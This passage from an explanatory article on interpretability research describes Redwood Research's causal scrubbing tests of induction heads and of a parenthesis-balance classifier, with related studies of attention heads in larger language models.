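The researchers were happy with this score but not with the hypothesis, because it exempts half of the layer 0 heads from the test. Whatever those heads contribute to the queries and keys therefore counts as explained. For hypothesis 4, they tried to describe what heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 do and to test that description.

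They split each head's output into a simple formula and an error term, as causal scrubbing allows:

*a* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)

where *a* is a head's actual output and *b* is the output it would have if it attended only to the current token. The researchers computed *b* on the real text and took the error term, *a* − *b*, from the other text. If the heads matter only as extra sources of information about the current token, this replacement should do no harm.

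Suppose head 0.2 attends to three copies of " Democratic" with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and let *v* be the vector it copies from any of them. Then *a* = 0.5*v* + 0.3*v* + 0.2*v* = *v*. Since *b* is also *v*, the error term is zero. If the head also attends only to copies of the current token in the other text, the inserted error term is zero too, and the query receives exactly *v*. The weights no longer cause trouble because the test doesn't transfer them between texts.

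The error term isn't always zero. At " GOP", head 0.2 also attends to " Democratic" and " Party". The researchers thought this might support "soft" induction, in which an earlier A B makes the model assign higher probability to tokens like B after tokens like A. The rewrite discards this information from the queries, which lowered the score for queries only from 98 to 97 percent.

The joint score fell further, from 91 to 86 percent, mostly because of the keys. The researchers applied the rewrite only to the queries and computed the keys as in hypothesis 2, which restricts head 0.0 again. The score for the keys fell back from 97 to 91 percent.

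They still preferred hypothesis 4, though it scored five points lower, at 86 percent, because it was specific enough for the experiment to refute. Hypothesis 3 is only that four heads matter in some way. Hypothesis 4 adds that three of them affect the queries only through the current token, which rules out many other possibilities and permits more drastic replacements.

### Positions where the previous-token head looks elsewhere

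Hypothesis 5 deals with the keys, which were still degraded wherever head 0.0 attended to something other than the previous token in the other text. The researchers looked for patterns in these exceptions. When "I've" is written with a curly apostrophe, the tokenizer splits the apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". At a full stop, the head often attends more than usual to the full stop itself.

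From such cases they wrote a simple rule. A position is atypical if any of the following holds:

- The previous token is part of one of four quotation marks or apostrophes.
- The previous token is "a" or "an".
- The current token is a full stop or "to".

All other positions are typical. The hypothesis is that this distinction is the only thing about the text that affects the head's attention. To test it, the researchers took the attention weights at each position from another text where that position was of the same type. This was the first induction hypothesis to use causal scrubbing's matching step.

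The score for keys rose from 91 to 94 percent and the joint score from 86 to 89. The researchers acknowledged that the rule is "clearly somewhat wrong". For instance, the head attends two tokens back after "a" but not at a full stop, yet the rule allows swaps between the two. They also knew of other exceptions they had not tried to cover.

Redwood's posts give both 86 and 89 percent as the final result because the main sequence ends with hypothesis 4, at 86 percent, and the researchers added hypothesis 5, at 89 percent, in an appendix.

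### Why three good scores can make a mediocre one

The standard account's joint score was close to the product of its three separate scores. The same was true of every refinement, to within about one percentage point, though the researchers did not comment on this pattern.

| Hypothesis | Queries × keys × values | Product | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 | 36% | 35% |
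| 1 | 0.76 × 0.86 × 0.97 | 63% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.87 × 0.91 × 0.97 | 77% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97 | 92% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.97 × 0.91 × 0.97 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.97 | 88% | 89% |

The likely reason is that an induction head has to both attend to the right token and copy the right information from it. Suppose the restrictions on queries and keys reduce attention on "ley" to 60 percent of its usual level, and the restriction on values leaves 90 percent of the useful signal in what the head copies. The prediction then gets 54 percent of the usual boost. Queries and keys multiply too, since the score that sets the attention weight is their dot product. This calculation is only illustrative, because attention weights and log loss are both nonlinear, and percentages of loss need not multiply exactly.

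Six rows are also weaker evidence than they seem, because when the shortfalls are small, subtracting their sum from 100 gives nearly the same answer as multiplying the scores. For hypotheses 2 to 5, subtraction predicts 75, 92, 85 and 88 percent, which is as accurate as the products. The two rules differ clearly only for the standard account, where subtraction predicts 20 percent. They differ slightly for hypothesis 1, where subtraction predicts 59 percent.

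The retest by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows that the joint score doesn't always match the product of the separate scores. Their versions of the three original claims scored 49 percent for queries, 53 percent for keys and 64 percent for values. The product is 17 percent, but the measured joint score was 28 percent. Their next hypothesis had a product of 35 percent and a joint score of 49 percent. They measured performance differently from the original test, which may explain the mismatch.

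### A stricter score for the same heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared the loss on each token before and after the replacements and averaged the absolute differences. A token that the altered model predicts better thus counts against the hypothesis as much as one it predicts worse. In one article, "Newport Folk" appears early, and a later "Newport" is followed by "Jazz". The original model uses induction and predicts "Folk". With part of its induction removed, it makes this mistake less often and has a lower loss on "Jazz". In an ordinary average, this improvement would offset a worse prediction elsewhere. They also scored the model on all the text instead of only the tokens where induction is useful.

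The researchers' refinements resemble those of 2022 but produce lower scores. The standard account explained 28 percent of the two heads' effect. Adding the routes through every layer 0 head from the relevant token raised this to 49 percent, and a three-token window raised it to 55. The gain from the extra routes was again large for queries, from 49 to 73 percent, but tiny for keys, from about 53 to 56. The researchers took this as a sign that the keys also depend on tokens before the previous one.

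The researchers looked at the tokens whose loss had changed most to find what was still missing. The altered model tended to do worse on tokens such as "Bat", from the name Batiste, and "Newport" when these had already appeared in the text. The researchers proposed that head 1.5 does parroting as well as induction, meaning that it attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, such as names, whatever the current token is, and copies them. On another text, the head repeatedly attended to "Brazil" and "UFC".

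The three-token hypothesis left about 24 percent of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction is useful. It left about 54 percent unexplained on less common tokens that had already appeared in the text, where copying helps for whatever reason.

Parroting requires the key at "Brazil" to contain information about "Brazil" itself, which the standard account excludes. When the researchers let this information into the keys of head 1.5, the score rose to 73.5 percent, so some of what the standard account had failed to explain was probably not induction. The 2022 test of hypothesis 2 also let the keys use their own token, so part of its gain may have come from parroting rather than longer matches.

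### How heads in larger models choose where to attend

Later studies examined induction heads in much larger models. None used causal scrubbing, so there is no score to compare with 89 percent, but their findings are relevant to whether the missing parts were specific to one small network.

Longer matches also draw more attention in Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured the attention of all 1,024 of its heads on passages from four novels. He compared the attention on a token that followed an earlier match with the head's average attention at the same distance. The ratio was 1.71 after a one-token match, 3.80 after a two-token match, and 4.6 after a match of three or more tokens. Of the 107 heads that responded strongly to a one-token match, 101 responded more strongly to longer ones. As in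 Redwood's model, most of the increase came with the second token.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows how one mechanism can use matches of several lengths. It constructs a transformer whose second layer scores earlier positions by how much of the preceding context matches. With one setting, the layer attends only to full matches. With another, it spreads its attention over full and partial matches.

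The length of the match isn't the only thing that matters. Oskin compared 16 heads that copy from distant text with a simple rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching run of tokens. When the heads' choice of occurrence yielded a prediction, that prediction was right and the rule's was wrong about a tenth of the time. In nearly four-fifths of these cases, the occurrence the heads chose had no matching token before it. In one example, the model completed "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Such cases have little overlap almost by definition, since the rule would otherwise have found them. Oskin also didn't disable any heads to test their role. Still, the cases suggest that some heads use information about the scene or the people in it, which a three-token window would miss.

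Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied what induction heads do when the current token has several earlier occurrences. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row. In layer 15, one induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to it. One of these also came to distinguish between three scrambled versions of the phrase. At first it attended to all of them, but after three repetitions it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current version.

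A single description of "the induction head" therefore doesn't fit even the heads within one layer. However, these results come from attention patterns on a few artificial prompts, and attention patterns alone don't show how much each head affects the predictions.

A longer study, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025), tested this by disabling heads. The sequences consisted of blocks that contain the same tokens in different orders. For example, *c* comes before *a* in the block *b c a*, but before *b* in the block *c b a*. To predict the token after *c*, a head has to take account of the block rather than attend to every token that has followed *c*. In each Qwen2.5 model tested, some induction heads in later layers learned to do this within the sequence, while those in earlier layers did not. Disabling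 all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance.

The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". A head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in layer 2 attended to both about equally. The word that identifies the city, "Alamo", lies outside the last three tokens, so a window that captured most of what Redwood's two-layer model used would miss it.

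Saanum and colleagues' most surprising result came from disabling head 4 in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which always attends to the previous token. Under the standard account, this should stop an induction head from finding the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Yet an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to those tokens, though it almost completely lost its ability to choose the ones from the right block. The researchers concluded that previous-token heads in successive layers pass information forward from further and further back. Other heads may still have supplied the identity of the previous token, so the experiment doesn't show that this information is unimportant. But it shows that one head with a simple attention pattern can carry information about more than the token it attends to. This was impossible in Redwood's model because layer 0 heads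 read only embeddings.

Induction heads can also match tokens that are not identical. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied induction heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Heads in early layers often matched tokens literally, while those in middle layers matched words across languages, opposites, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" at the end of a line to the line break after "dream". The researchers broke the head's calculation into features, which are interpretable directions in the network's activations. The query contained a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, the key contained one for a line break after a similar sound, and the head copied the line break.

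All of the fuzziness in this example is in the queries and keys, where Redwood's separate tests had also found most of the gaps in the standard account. But this analysis covers only one head on one strongly activating example, and it depends on how well the features describe the activations.

The account of copying doesn't hold for every head that helps repeat text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished token induction heads from concept induction heads, which copy whole words. They identified concept heads by inserting a head's output into the model as it processed an altered text, then checking whether this made the second token of the coming word more likely before the model had produced the first. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window",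 "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", while its concept heads attend to "ane", where the network has gathered information about the whole word.

A concept head departs from the standard account in both where it attends and what it copies. An embedding of "ane" alone would not identify the word as "windowpane", so the head's values have to depend on earlier layers. Redwood's 97 percent figure for values shows that the two heads in its small model work mostly with individual tokens, but that result can't be extended to concept heads.

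Feucht and colleagues also disabled the two kinds of head separately. Without the main token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and find synonyms. Without the main concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and opposites but could still copy random tokens. It could still copy ordinary English words after either intervention. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy verbatim. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effect of disabling token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

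## The parenthesis checker: which attention heads run which check

Redwood Research also tested a network that classifies strings of opening and closing parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced string, every opening parenthesis pairs with a later closing one, so "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. A short algorithm gives the right answer for any string, whereas nobody could list in advance everything an induction head should do. The researchers chose such a well-defined task so that they could concentrate on finding a complete explanation and checking it carefully. In earlier, unpublished work, they had analyzed the network by hand and assigned a role to each important component. They then used causal scrubbing to test this account.

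### The network and its test data

The checker is a transformer with three layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP layer. It accepts strings of up to 40 parentheses. A start marker occupies position 0, the parentheses begin at position 1, and an end marker follows the last one. The network gives its answer at position 0. Unlike the language model in the induction experiments, it has no causal mask, so each position can attend to later ones. With a causal mask, position 0 could not receive any information about the parentheses, which all come after it.

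About 92 percent of the training data consisted of random strings of even length. Balanced strings are rare among these, so the researchers raised their share to about 26 percent. The rest included odd-length strings, the empty string and tricky strings that other networks had misclassified. The tests use only the random strings, because the network does poorly on the tricky ones and the researchers wanted to explain something it does well. On random strings, the network is right 99.99 percent of the time, with a loss of 0.0003.

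That loss counts as 100 percent on the scale of loss recovered. Shuffling the network's outputs among the strings gives a loss of 4.30, which is the 0 percent baseline.

The shuffled outputs are still right 61 percent of the time, because two strings paired at random often have the same label (0.26² + 0.74² is about 0.61). But when the labels differ, the network typically gives the correct label a probability below one in 50,000.

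This baseline makes the scale lenient. A predictor that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 percent would have a loss of about 0.57 and would score about 87 percent. Accuracy is a useful second measure because the same predictor would classify only 74 percent of the strings correctly.

### The algorithm

One way to check a string is to read it from right to left and keep a running depth, adding one at each closing parenthesis and subtracting one at each opening parenthesis. The string is balanced if the depth never becomes negative and ends at zero.

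The researchers think the network uses proportions instead. For each position *i*, let *n*(*i*) be the number of parentheses from *i* to the end of the string, and let

*p*(*i*) = (opening parentheses from *i* to the end) / *n*(*i*)

The depth at *i* is then *n*(*i*) × (1 − 2*p*(*i*)). It is zero when *p*(*i*) is 0.5 and negative when *p*(*i*) is greater than 0.5, which gives two tests:

- **Count test:** *p*(1) = 0.5, so the whole string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.
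- **Horizon test:** *p*(*i*) ≤ 0.5 at every position, so no opening parenthesis remains unclosed.

One sentence in the researchers' write-up reverses the second inequality, so that a string fails when the proportion drops below 0.5. The definition just before it and the appendix both give the version above.

Reading from left to right would work equally well. The researchers suspect that the network processes the string from the right because it produces its output at the left end. The table shows *p* for one balanced string and three unbalanced ones.

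| String | *p*(1) | *p*(2) | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | Count test | Horizon test | Starts with "(" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| "()))" | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| "())(" | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| ")(()" | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | Pass | Fail | No |

The string "()))" has too many closing parentheses but leaves no parenthesis open, so it fails only the count test. The string "())(" has equal counts, but nothing closes its final parenthesis, so it fails only the horizon test.

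The string ")(()" also has equal counts, but it begins with a closing parenthesis. It fails the horizon test at position 2, where two of the three remaining parentheses are opening ones. Every string with equal counts and a closing parenthesis at the start fails there, because the rest must contain one more opening parenthesis than closing ones. A separate check on the first parenthesis is therefore unnecessary, but the researchers believed that the network makes one, using the same heads that carry the result of the count test. They combined the two checks into one, called the start-and-count test here, which a string passes if it starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal counts.

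Other networks rely on only some of these checks. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small classifiers on strings that were either balanced or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could classify them all correctly by counting alone. They then tested the networks on strings with equal counts but incorrect nesting. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, another rejected most, and a few networks classified strings by their first parenthesis. *Patterning* (2026) uses the same kind of training data as an example of a task that more than one algorithm solves perfectly.

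Li and colleagues suggest that the first-parenthesis rule is left over from early training, when it's a useful shortcut because it gets every balanced string and half of the unbalanced ones right. The unnecessary check in Redwood's network might have a similar origin, although the two groups used different networks and training data.

### The job of each component

The researchers' informal account assigns the steps of the algorithm as follows:

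- **Head 0.0** attends about equally to its own position and all later ones. It copies a vector from each opening parenthesis and a vector in nearly the opposite direction from each closing one. The average of these vectors encodes *p*(*i*).
- **The MLP layers in layers 0 and 1** turn the proportions into yes-or-no features. At position 1 they compute the start-and-count test, and at every position they compute whether the horizon test holds there.
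- **Heads 1.0 and 2.0** copy the result of the start-and-count test from position 1 to position 0.
- **Head 2.1** combines the horizon results from all positions. In practice it attends to positions where the test fails, and this makes it write evidence for "unbalanced" at position 0.

Under this account, the network rejects "())(" because of its last parenthesis. At position 4, head 0.0 attends only to an opening parenthesis, so *p*(4) is 1 and the MLP layers mark a failure. Head 2.1 attends to that position and writes evidence for "unbalanced". Heads 1.0 and 2.0 indicate a pass on the other test, because the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The network should answer "balanced" only if the string passes both tests, so the evidence from head 2.1 has to outweigh the output of heads 1.0 and 2.0.

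Li and colleagues found many heads whose attention, like that of head 2.1, distinguished positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't. Networks with such heads usually rejected badly nested strings. But disabling the heads showed that some types had made the networks less likely to follow the nesting rule.

### Testing the three heads that write the answer

The researchers separated what heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 add directly to the residual stream at position 0 from everything else there. Their basic hypothesis is that only these three contributions are important. The table gives the result of each experiment, averaged over 2,000 scrubbed runs. The loss for the control is calculated from its percentage.

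| Experiment | Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1.0 and 2.0 report the count test, 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, but with the start-and-count test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | As 1b, and 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0 and the first parenthesis | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Control | As 2a, but with head 0.0's output from a random string | about 0.69 | 84% | |
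| 2b | As 2a, and head 0.0 writes *p* along one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |

Experiment 1a uses only the count test and the horizon test. Each scrubbed run takes its label from a reference string and its activations from four others. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 run on two different strings, each with the same count result as the reference string. Head 2.1 runs on a string with the same horizon result. A random string supplies everything else that reaches position 0, including the direct contributions of the MLP layers, head 1.1 and both heads in layer 0.

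Suppose the reference string is "(())". Head 2.0 may run on ")(()", which also has equal counts, and head 2.1 may run on "()))", which also passes the horizon test. Both replacement strings are unbalanced, but if the hypothesis is right, the network should still output "balanced".

Each head's string passes through all the earlier layers before reaching the head, so this experiment tests what information the heads output but not how they compute it.

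The scrubbed model recovered 88 percent, with a loss of 0.52. It was heavily biased towards answering "unbalanced", with an average loss of 0.25 on unbalanced strings and 1.31 on balanced ones. A network would get a loss of 1.31 if it always gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.27.

This may be because head 2.0 also checks the first parenthesis. In the worked example, running it on ")(()" would then make it write evidence for "unbalanced", even though the label is "balanced". The researchers had reason to expect this, because a plot of the heads' outputs made before the tests showed that head 2.0's output pushed toward "unbalanced" on strings that start with a closing parenthesis.

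Experiment 1b replaces the count test with the start-and-count test. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 can no longer run on strings such as ")(()" in place of a balanced reference string, but they now can in place of one that fails the test. If the heads ignored the first parenthesis, the second change should have hurt performance, because they would signal a pass on ")(()" when they should signal a failure.

The score rose to 93 percent. The loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced strings. Both decreases support the claim that these heads check the first parenthesis.

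The researchers acknowledged that they would not have found the mistake from the score in experiment 1a alone. Most strings get the same result on the count test and the start-and-count test, so naming the wrong one lowered the score by only five points. Redwood Research lists this insensitivity to closely correlated features among the method's limitations. The researchers suggest running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether one component is scrubbed, then checking which replacement inputs lowered the score.

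Experiment 1b is much stronger evidence than 1a when both are compared with the constant predictor. The loss in 1b is 0.30, about half the constant predictor's 0.57, while the loss in 1a is 0.52, which is barely better. The scrubbed models retain information in both experiments, since they classify about 90 percent of strings correctly, compared with 74 percent for the constant predictor.

### Tracing the count test to head 0.0

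Experiment 2a adds the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 need only their input at position 1, where they depend on the output of head 0.0 and the embedding. The output of head 0.0 encodes the share of opening parentheses in the whole string, and the embedding identifies the first parenthesis.

The hypothesis doesn't specify how this information reaches the later heads. Head 0.0's output can travel through any component in between, including the MLP layers. So can the embedding, except that the researchers excluded its routes through the attention heads in layer 0.

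The algorithm draws separate strings for head 0.0's output and the embedding. If head 2.0's output must indicate a pass, head 0.0's output comes from a string that passes the start-and-count test, such as "()()". The embedding only has to come from a string that starts with an opening parenthesis, so it could come from "()))", which fails the test. All the other inputs along this route come from a random string. The algorithm draws a separate set of strings for head 1.0, and head 2.1 still runs on a complete string, as in experiment 1b.

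The scrubbed model recovered 88 percent, five points less than in experiment 1b. (The reported loss of 0.55 corresponds to just over 87 percent.) Some drop was likely, since the claim is more specific than the one in 1b. The researchers also had early evidence of a route that the hypothesis leaves out. Head 1.1 seems to detect some horizon failures and copy this information to position 1, where head 2.0 uses it as evidence that the string is unbalanced. Experiment 2a treats this route as unimportant, which probably explains part of the drop.

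The researchers considered 88 percent good evidence that the account was a reasonable approximation. To check whether head 0.0 mattered, they ran a control in which its output in these paths came from a random string. This removed any information the output carried about the balance of opening and closing parentheses, but the scrubbed model still recovered 84 percent.

The claim about head 0.0 therefore accounts for only about four of the 88 points. The researchers described the difference as significant, and it indicates that heads 1.0 and 2.0 use what head 0.0 computes. But someone who saw only the 88 percent could easily think the experiment had confirmed the whole route from head 0.0 to the answer.

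Experiment 1b, where heads 1.0 and 2.0 received complete strings, is a better comparison. The control scores nine points lower than 1b, and specifying head 0.0's role as in 2a recovers four of those points. Measured by loss, it recovers a little over a third of the difference. The rest is presumably due partly to the route through head 1.1 and to any errors in how the hypothesis describes the information at position 1.

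The control scores so well partly because the scale is lenient, and even the constant predictor scores higher on it. The other checks also still catch many unbalanced strings. The random replacement affects only the paths through heads 1.0 and 2.0, so head 2.1 still carries the result of the horizon test. This test catches every string with too many opening parentheses, because *p*(1) is then greater than 0.5. The embedding at position 1 still shows whether the string starts correctly. The count test is needed only for strings such as "()))", which start correctly and leave nothing open but have too many closing parentheses.

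### A single direction for the proportion

The last claim about the count test concerns how head 0.0 encodes *p*. The researchers examined the vector that the head copies from each position before it takes the weighted average. This vector points in nearly the same direction for all opening parentheses, regardless of position, and in nearly the opposite direction for all closing ones. The cosine similarity between the two average vectors was −0.995, where −1 means exactly opposite directions.

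Call these average vectors *h*(open) and *h*(close). If the head attends equally to every position from *i* to the end, a share *p* of its attention falls on opening parentheses and the rest on closing ones. Its output is then

*p* × *h*(open) + (1 − *p*) × *h*(close)

which is the same as

(*h*(open) + *h*(close)) / 2 + (2*p* − 1) × (*h*(open) − *h*(close)) / 2

The first term is the same for every string, so only the second, which the researchers called φ(*p*), carries information. It is zero when the counts are equal, points one way when there are more opening parentheses, and the other way when there are more closing ones.

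This derivation requires that the head's attention scores not depend on whether the other positions hold opening or closing parentheses. The researchers showed that this is nearly true, but only when the head attends from an opening parenthesis. That is enough for the start-and-count test, since a string that begins with a closing parenthesis fails anyway. The head also attends somewhat to earlier positions, which makes *p* less accurate further along the string than at position 1, where there are no earlier parentheses.

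In experiment 2b, the researchers split head 0.0's output at position 1 into φ(*p*) and an error term. The error term could come from any string, but φ(*p*) had to come from a string with the right result on the start-and-count test. The score stayed at 88 percent. The loss is 0.53 in the results table and 0.56 in the text. Neither differs meaningfully from the 0.55 of experiment 2a, given a standard error of about 0.04.

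The researchers concluded that they were right about how head 0.0 represents the proportion. They added that the result should not increase confidence in which proportion the head computes for each string, because a mistake there would already have lowered the score in 2a. The control also shows that 2b was a limited test of φ. If φ had captured nothing useful, the test would have randomised everything informative in head 0.0's output at position 1, much as the control did, and the score would probably have fallen by only about four points.

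A quantity that researchers can read clearly from a network's activations may have little effect on its answers. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studied small transformers that predict which of 20 to 40 kinds of bracket should close next. The researchers could estimate the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions that encode it had almost no effect on accuracy. Preventing the second layer's head from attending to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points.

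Their task differs from Redwood's. The right closing bracket depends on the most recent unclosed opening bracket, so a network can predict it without knowing the depth, whereas a parenthesis checker has to compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Still, Sharma and colleagues found that the depth information helps direct the head's attention.

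## The parenthesis checker: the full explanation recovered 72 percent

Experiments 2a and 2b traced the start-and-count test back to head 0.0 but did not trace the horizon test in the same way. Head 2.1, whose output gives the result of the horizon test, had always run on one complete string with the right overall result. The researchers next tested how the head arrives at that result.

Chan and colleagues distinguish several ways of changing a hypothesis. Researchers can make it more specific, which usually lowers the score. They can also make it more accurate, by naming features closer to the ones the network uses, or more comprehensive, for instance by including a route they had treated as unimportant. Both of these changes should raise the score. Experiment 3a is a more specific version of 1b, and 3b is a more accurate version of 3a. Experiment 4 combines 3b with 2b's account of the start-and-count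 test.

| Experiment | Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | 1.0 and 2.0 report the start-and-count test, 2.1 the horizon test | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 3a | As 1b, and 2.1 needs only the horizon result at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 2b | As 1b, and 1.0 and 2.0 rely on the first parenthesis and on *p*, which head 0.0 writes along one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
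| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

### A different string at every position

In the informal account, head 2.1 only has to detect whether any position has failed the horizon test. If that is right, the residual stream it reads at position *i* could come from any string with the same horizon result at *i*.

Experiment 3a makes this replacement at every position at once. For the input to head 2.1, one run goes as follows:

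1. Draw a reference string, which supplies the label.
2. Draw a second string with the same overall horizon result. This string fixes the length *n* and the positions that should pass or fail.
3. For each position *i*, draw another string that has the required result at *i*. Run the first two layers on it and keep the residual stream at *i*.
4. Assemble these pieces into one sequence and run head 2.1 on it.

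Suppose the reference string is "(())" and the second string is "()()". The second string passes at all four positions, so each new string must pass at the position it supplies. For position 3, the algorithm may draw "((()". This string passes there because from position 3 onwards it reads "()", which is half opening parentheses. It fails at positions 1 and 2 and has three opening parentheses to one closing, but under the hypothesis none of that matters at position 3.

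The researchers also required the string drawn for position *i* to contain at least *i* parentheses. Otherwise an end marker could appear in the middle of the sequence, and head 2.1 might receive several end markers, which never happens with a real string. They thought a looser condition might be enough but did not try one.

The other condition concerns the end marker, where the residual stream carries some information about the last parenthesis. The researchers first suspected this after replacing one position at a time and looking for what the strings that caused high losses had in common. The information is useful because a string that ends with an opening parenthesis can't be balanced. The researchers therefore allowed swaps between end markers only when the last parentheses matched. This is the same as matching the horizon result at position *n*, where *p*(*n*) is 1 for an opening parenthesis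 and 0 for a closing one. Adding the condition lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

Even with these conditions, the score fell from 93 percent in experiment 1b to 77 percent, and the loss rose from 0.30 to 0.97. The scrubbed model was heavily biased towards answering "unbalanced". Its average loss on balanced strings was 3.61, compared with 0.65 in experiment 1b. A network would get a loss of 3.61 if it always gave the correct answer a probability of slightly under 3 percent.

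About 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so they account for roughly 0.94 of the total loss of 0.97. The loss on unbalanced strings must therefore have been well under 0.1, lower than the 0.18 in experiment 1b. Given the overall accuracy of 85 percent, the scrubbed model must have wrongly rejected about half of the balanced strings and misclassified very few unbalanced ones.

### How rare errors compound

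Head 2.1 checks for a failure at any position, so evidence of imbalance at one position can be enough to make the network classify the string as unbalanced. This is the right rule for real strings, because a single unclosed parenthesis makes the whole string unbalanced. But the horizon test only approximates what the network computes at each position. On some strings, the residual stream at position *i* contains evidence of imbalance even though the test passes there. In experiment 3a, such a string can supply the residual stream at position *i* for a balanced reference string, which gives head 2.1 false evidence of imbalance.

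An invented figure shows how quickly such signals add up. Suppose that 3 percent of the permitted samples carry a stray signal. For a string of 40 parentheses, the algorithm draws 40 samples independently, and the chance that none of them carries one is

0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30

At least one stray signal therefore reaches head 2.1 about 70 percent of the time. For a string of 20 parentheses, the chance is about 46 percent. Keeping the chance below 10 percent at length 40 would require a stray-signal rate below about 0.3 percent per position. A description of the network that is right for 97 percent of samples at each position could still make the scrubbed model reject most long balanced strings.

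The opposite error does much less damage. If a string fails the horizon test at four positions, and each sample drawn for those positions has a 10 percent chance of lacking the usual evidence of failure, all four will lack it only once in 10,000 runs. Head 2.1 needs just one sample with the evidence, so the misses rarely matter. This asymmetry would explain why the loss rose so steeply on balanced strings but fell on unbalanced ones.

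The researchers described causal scrubbing as "especially strict" when it tests this hypothesis. The low score is good evidence that the horizon result at each position isn't exactly what head 2.1 responds to, but it is a poor guide to how often the two differ, because the test magnifies small differences. The strictness does follow from the hypothesis, though, because if the horizon result were all that mattered at each position, combining 40 strings would be harmless.

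### An adjusted proportion

The researchers traced some of the stray signals to head 0.0. This head spreads some of its attention fairly evenly over earlier positions, so its output at a position depends partly on the parentheses before it. The informal account leaves out this spread of attention.

To allow for this, the researchers split a string of *n* parentheses at position *q*. The prefix is everything before *q*, and the suffix is everything from *q* onwards. Let *b*(*q*, *n*) be the share of head 0.0's attention that goes to the prefix. The adjusted proportion is

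*p*_adj(*q*) = *b*(*q*, *n*) × *p*_prefix + (1 − *b*(*q*, *n*)) × *p*_suffix

where *p*_prefix and *p*_suffix are the shares of opening parentheses in the two parts. The suffix share is the old *p*(*q*). The researchers estimated each *b* from the head's attention patterns. It depends on the position and the length of the string but not on which parentheses the string contains. The adjusted horizon test passes at *q* if *p*_adj(*q*) is at most 0.5.

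In the earlier example, the algorithm drew "((()" for position 3. The prefix "((" is all opening parentheses, and the suffix "()" is half opening. If *b* is 0.2, the adjusted proportion is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the string now fails at position 3, and the algorithm can no longer use it where the hypothesis requires a string that passes.

The new test must still classify every string correctly when combined with the count test. Otherwise the hypothesis would describe an algorithm that makes mistakes the network doesn't make. Chan and colleagues prove that it does, using two facts about the attention shares. At position 1 there is no prefix, so *b*(1, *n*) = 0 and the count test stays the same. At later positions,

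*b*(*q*, *n*) < (*q* − 1) / *n*

The right-hand side is the prefix's share of the string's length, so the inequality means that head 0.0 attends more to each position in the suffix than to each position in the prefix.

The share of opening parentheses in the whole string is also a weighted average of the prefix and suffix shares, with weights given by their lengths. Subtracting it from the adjusted proportion gives

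*p*_adj(*q*) − *p*(1) = ((*q* − 1)/*n* − *b*(*q*, *n*)) × (*p*_suffix − *p*_prefix)

The first factor is positive, so the adjusted proportion exceeds *p*(1) exactly when the suffix has a larger share of opening parentheses than the prefix. In a string that passes the count test, *p*(1) = 0.5. If the suffix share is above 0.5, the prefix share is below 0.5, and the adjusted proportion is above 0.5. Otherwise, the prefix share is at least 0.5, and the adjusted proportion is 0.5 or less. The old and new tests therefore agree at every position in these strings. They can disagree on strings with unequal counts, but the count test rejects those anyway.

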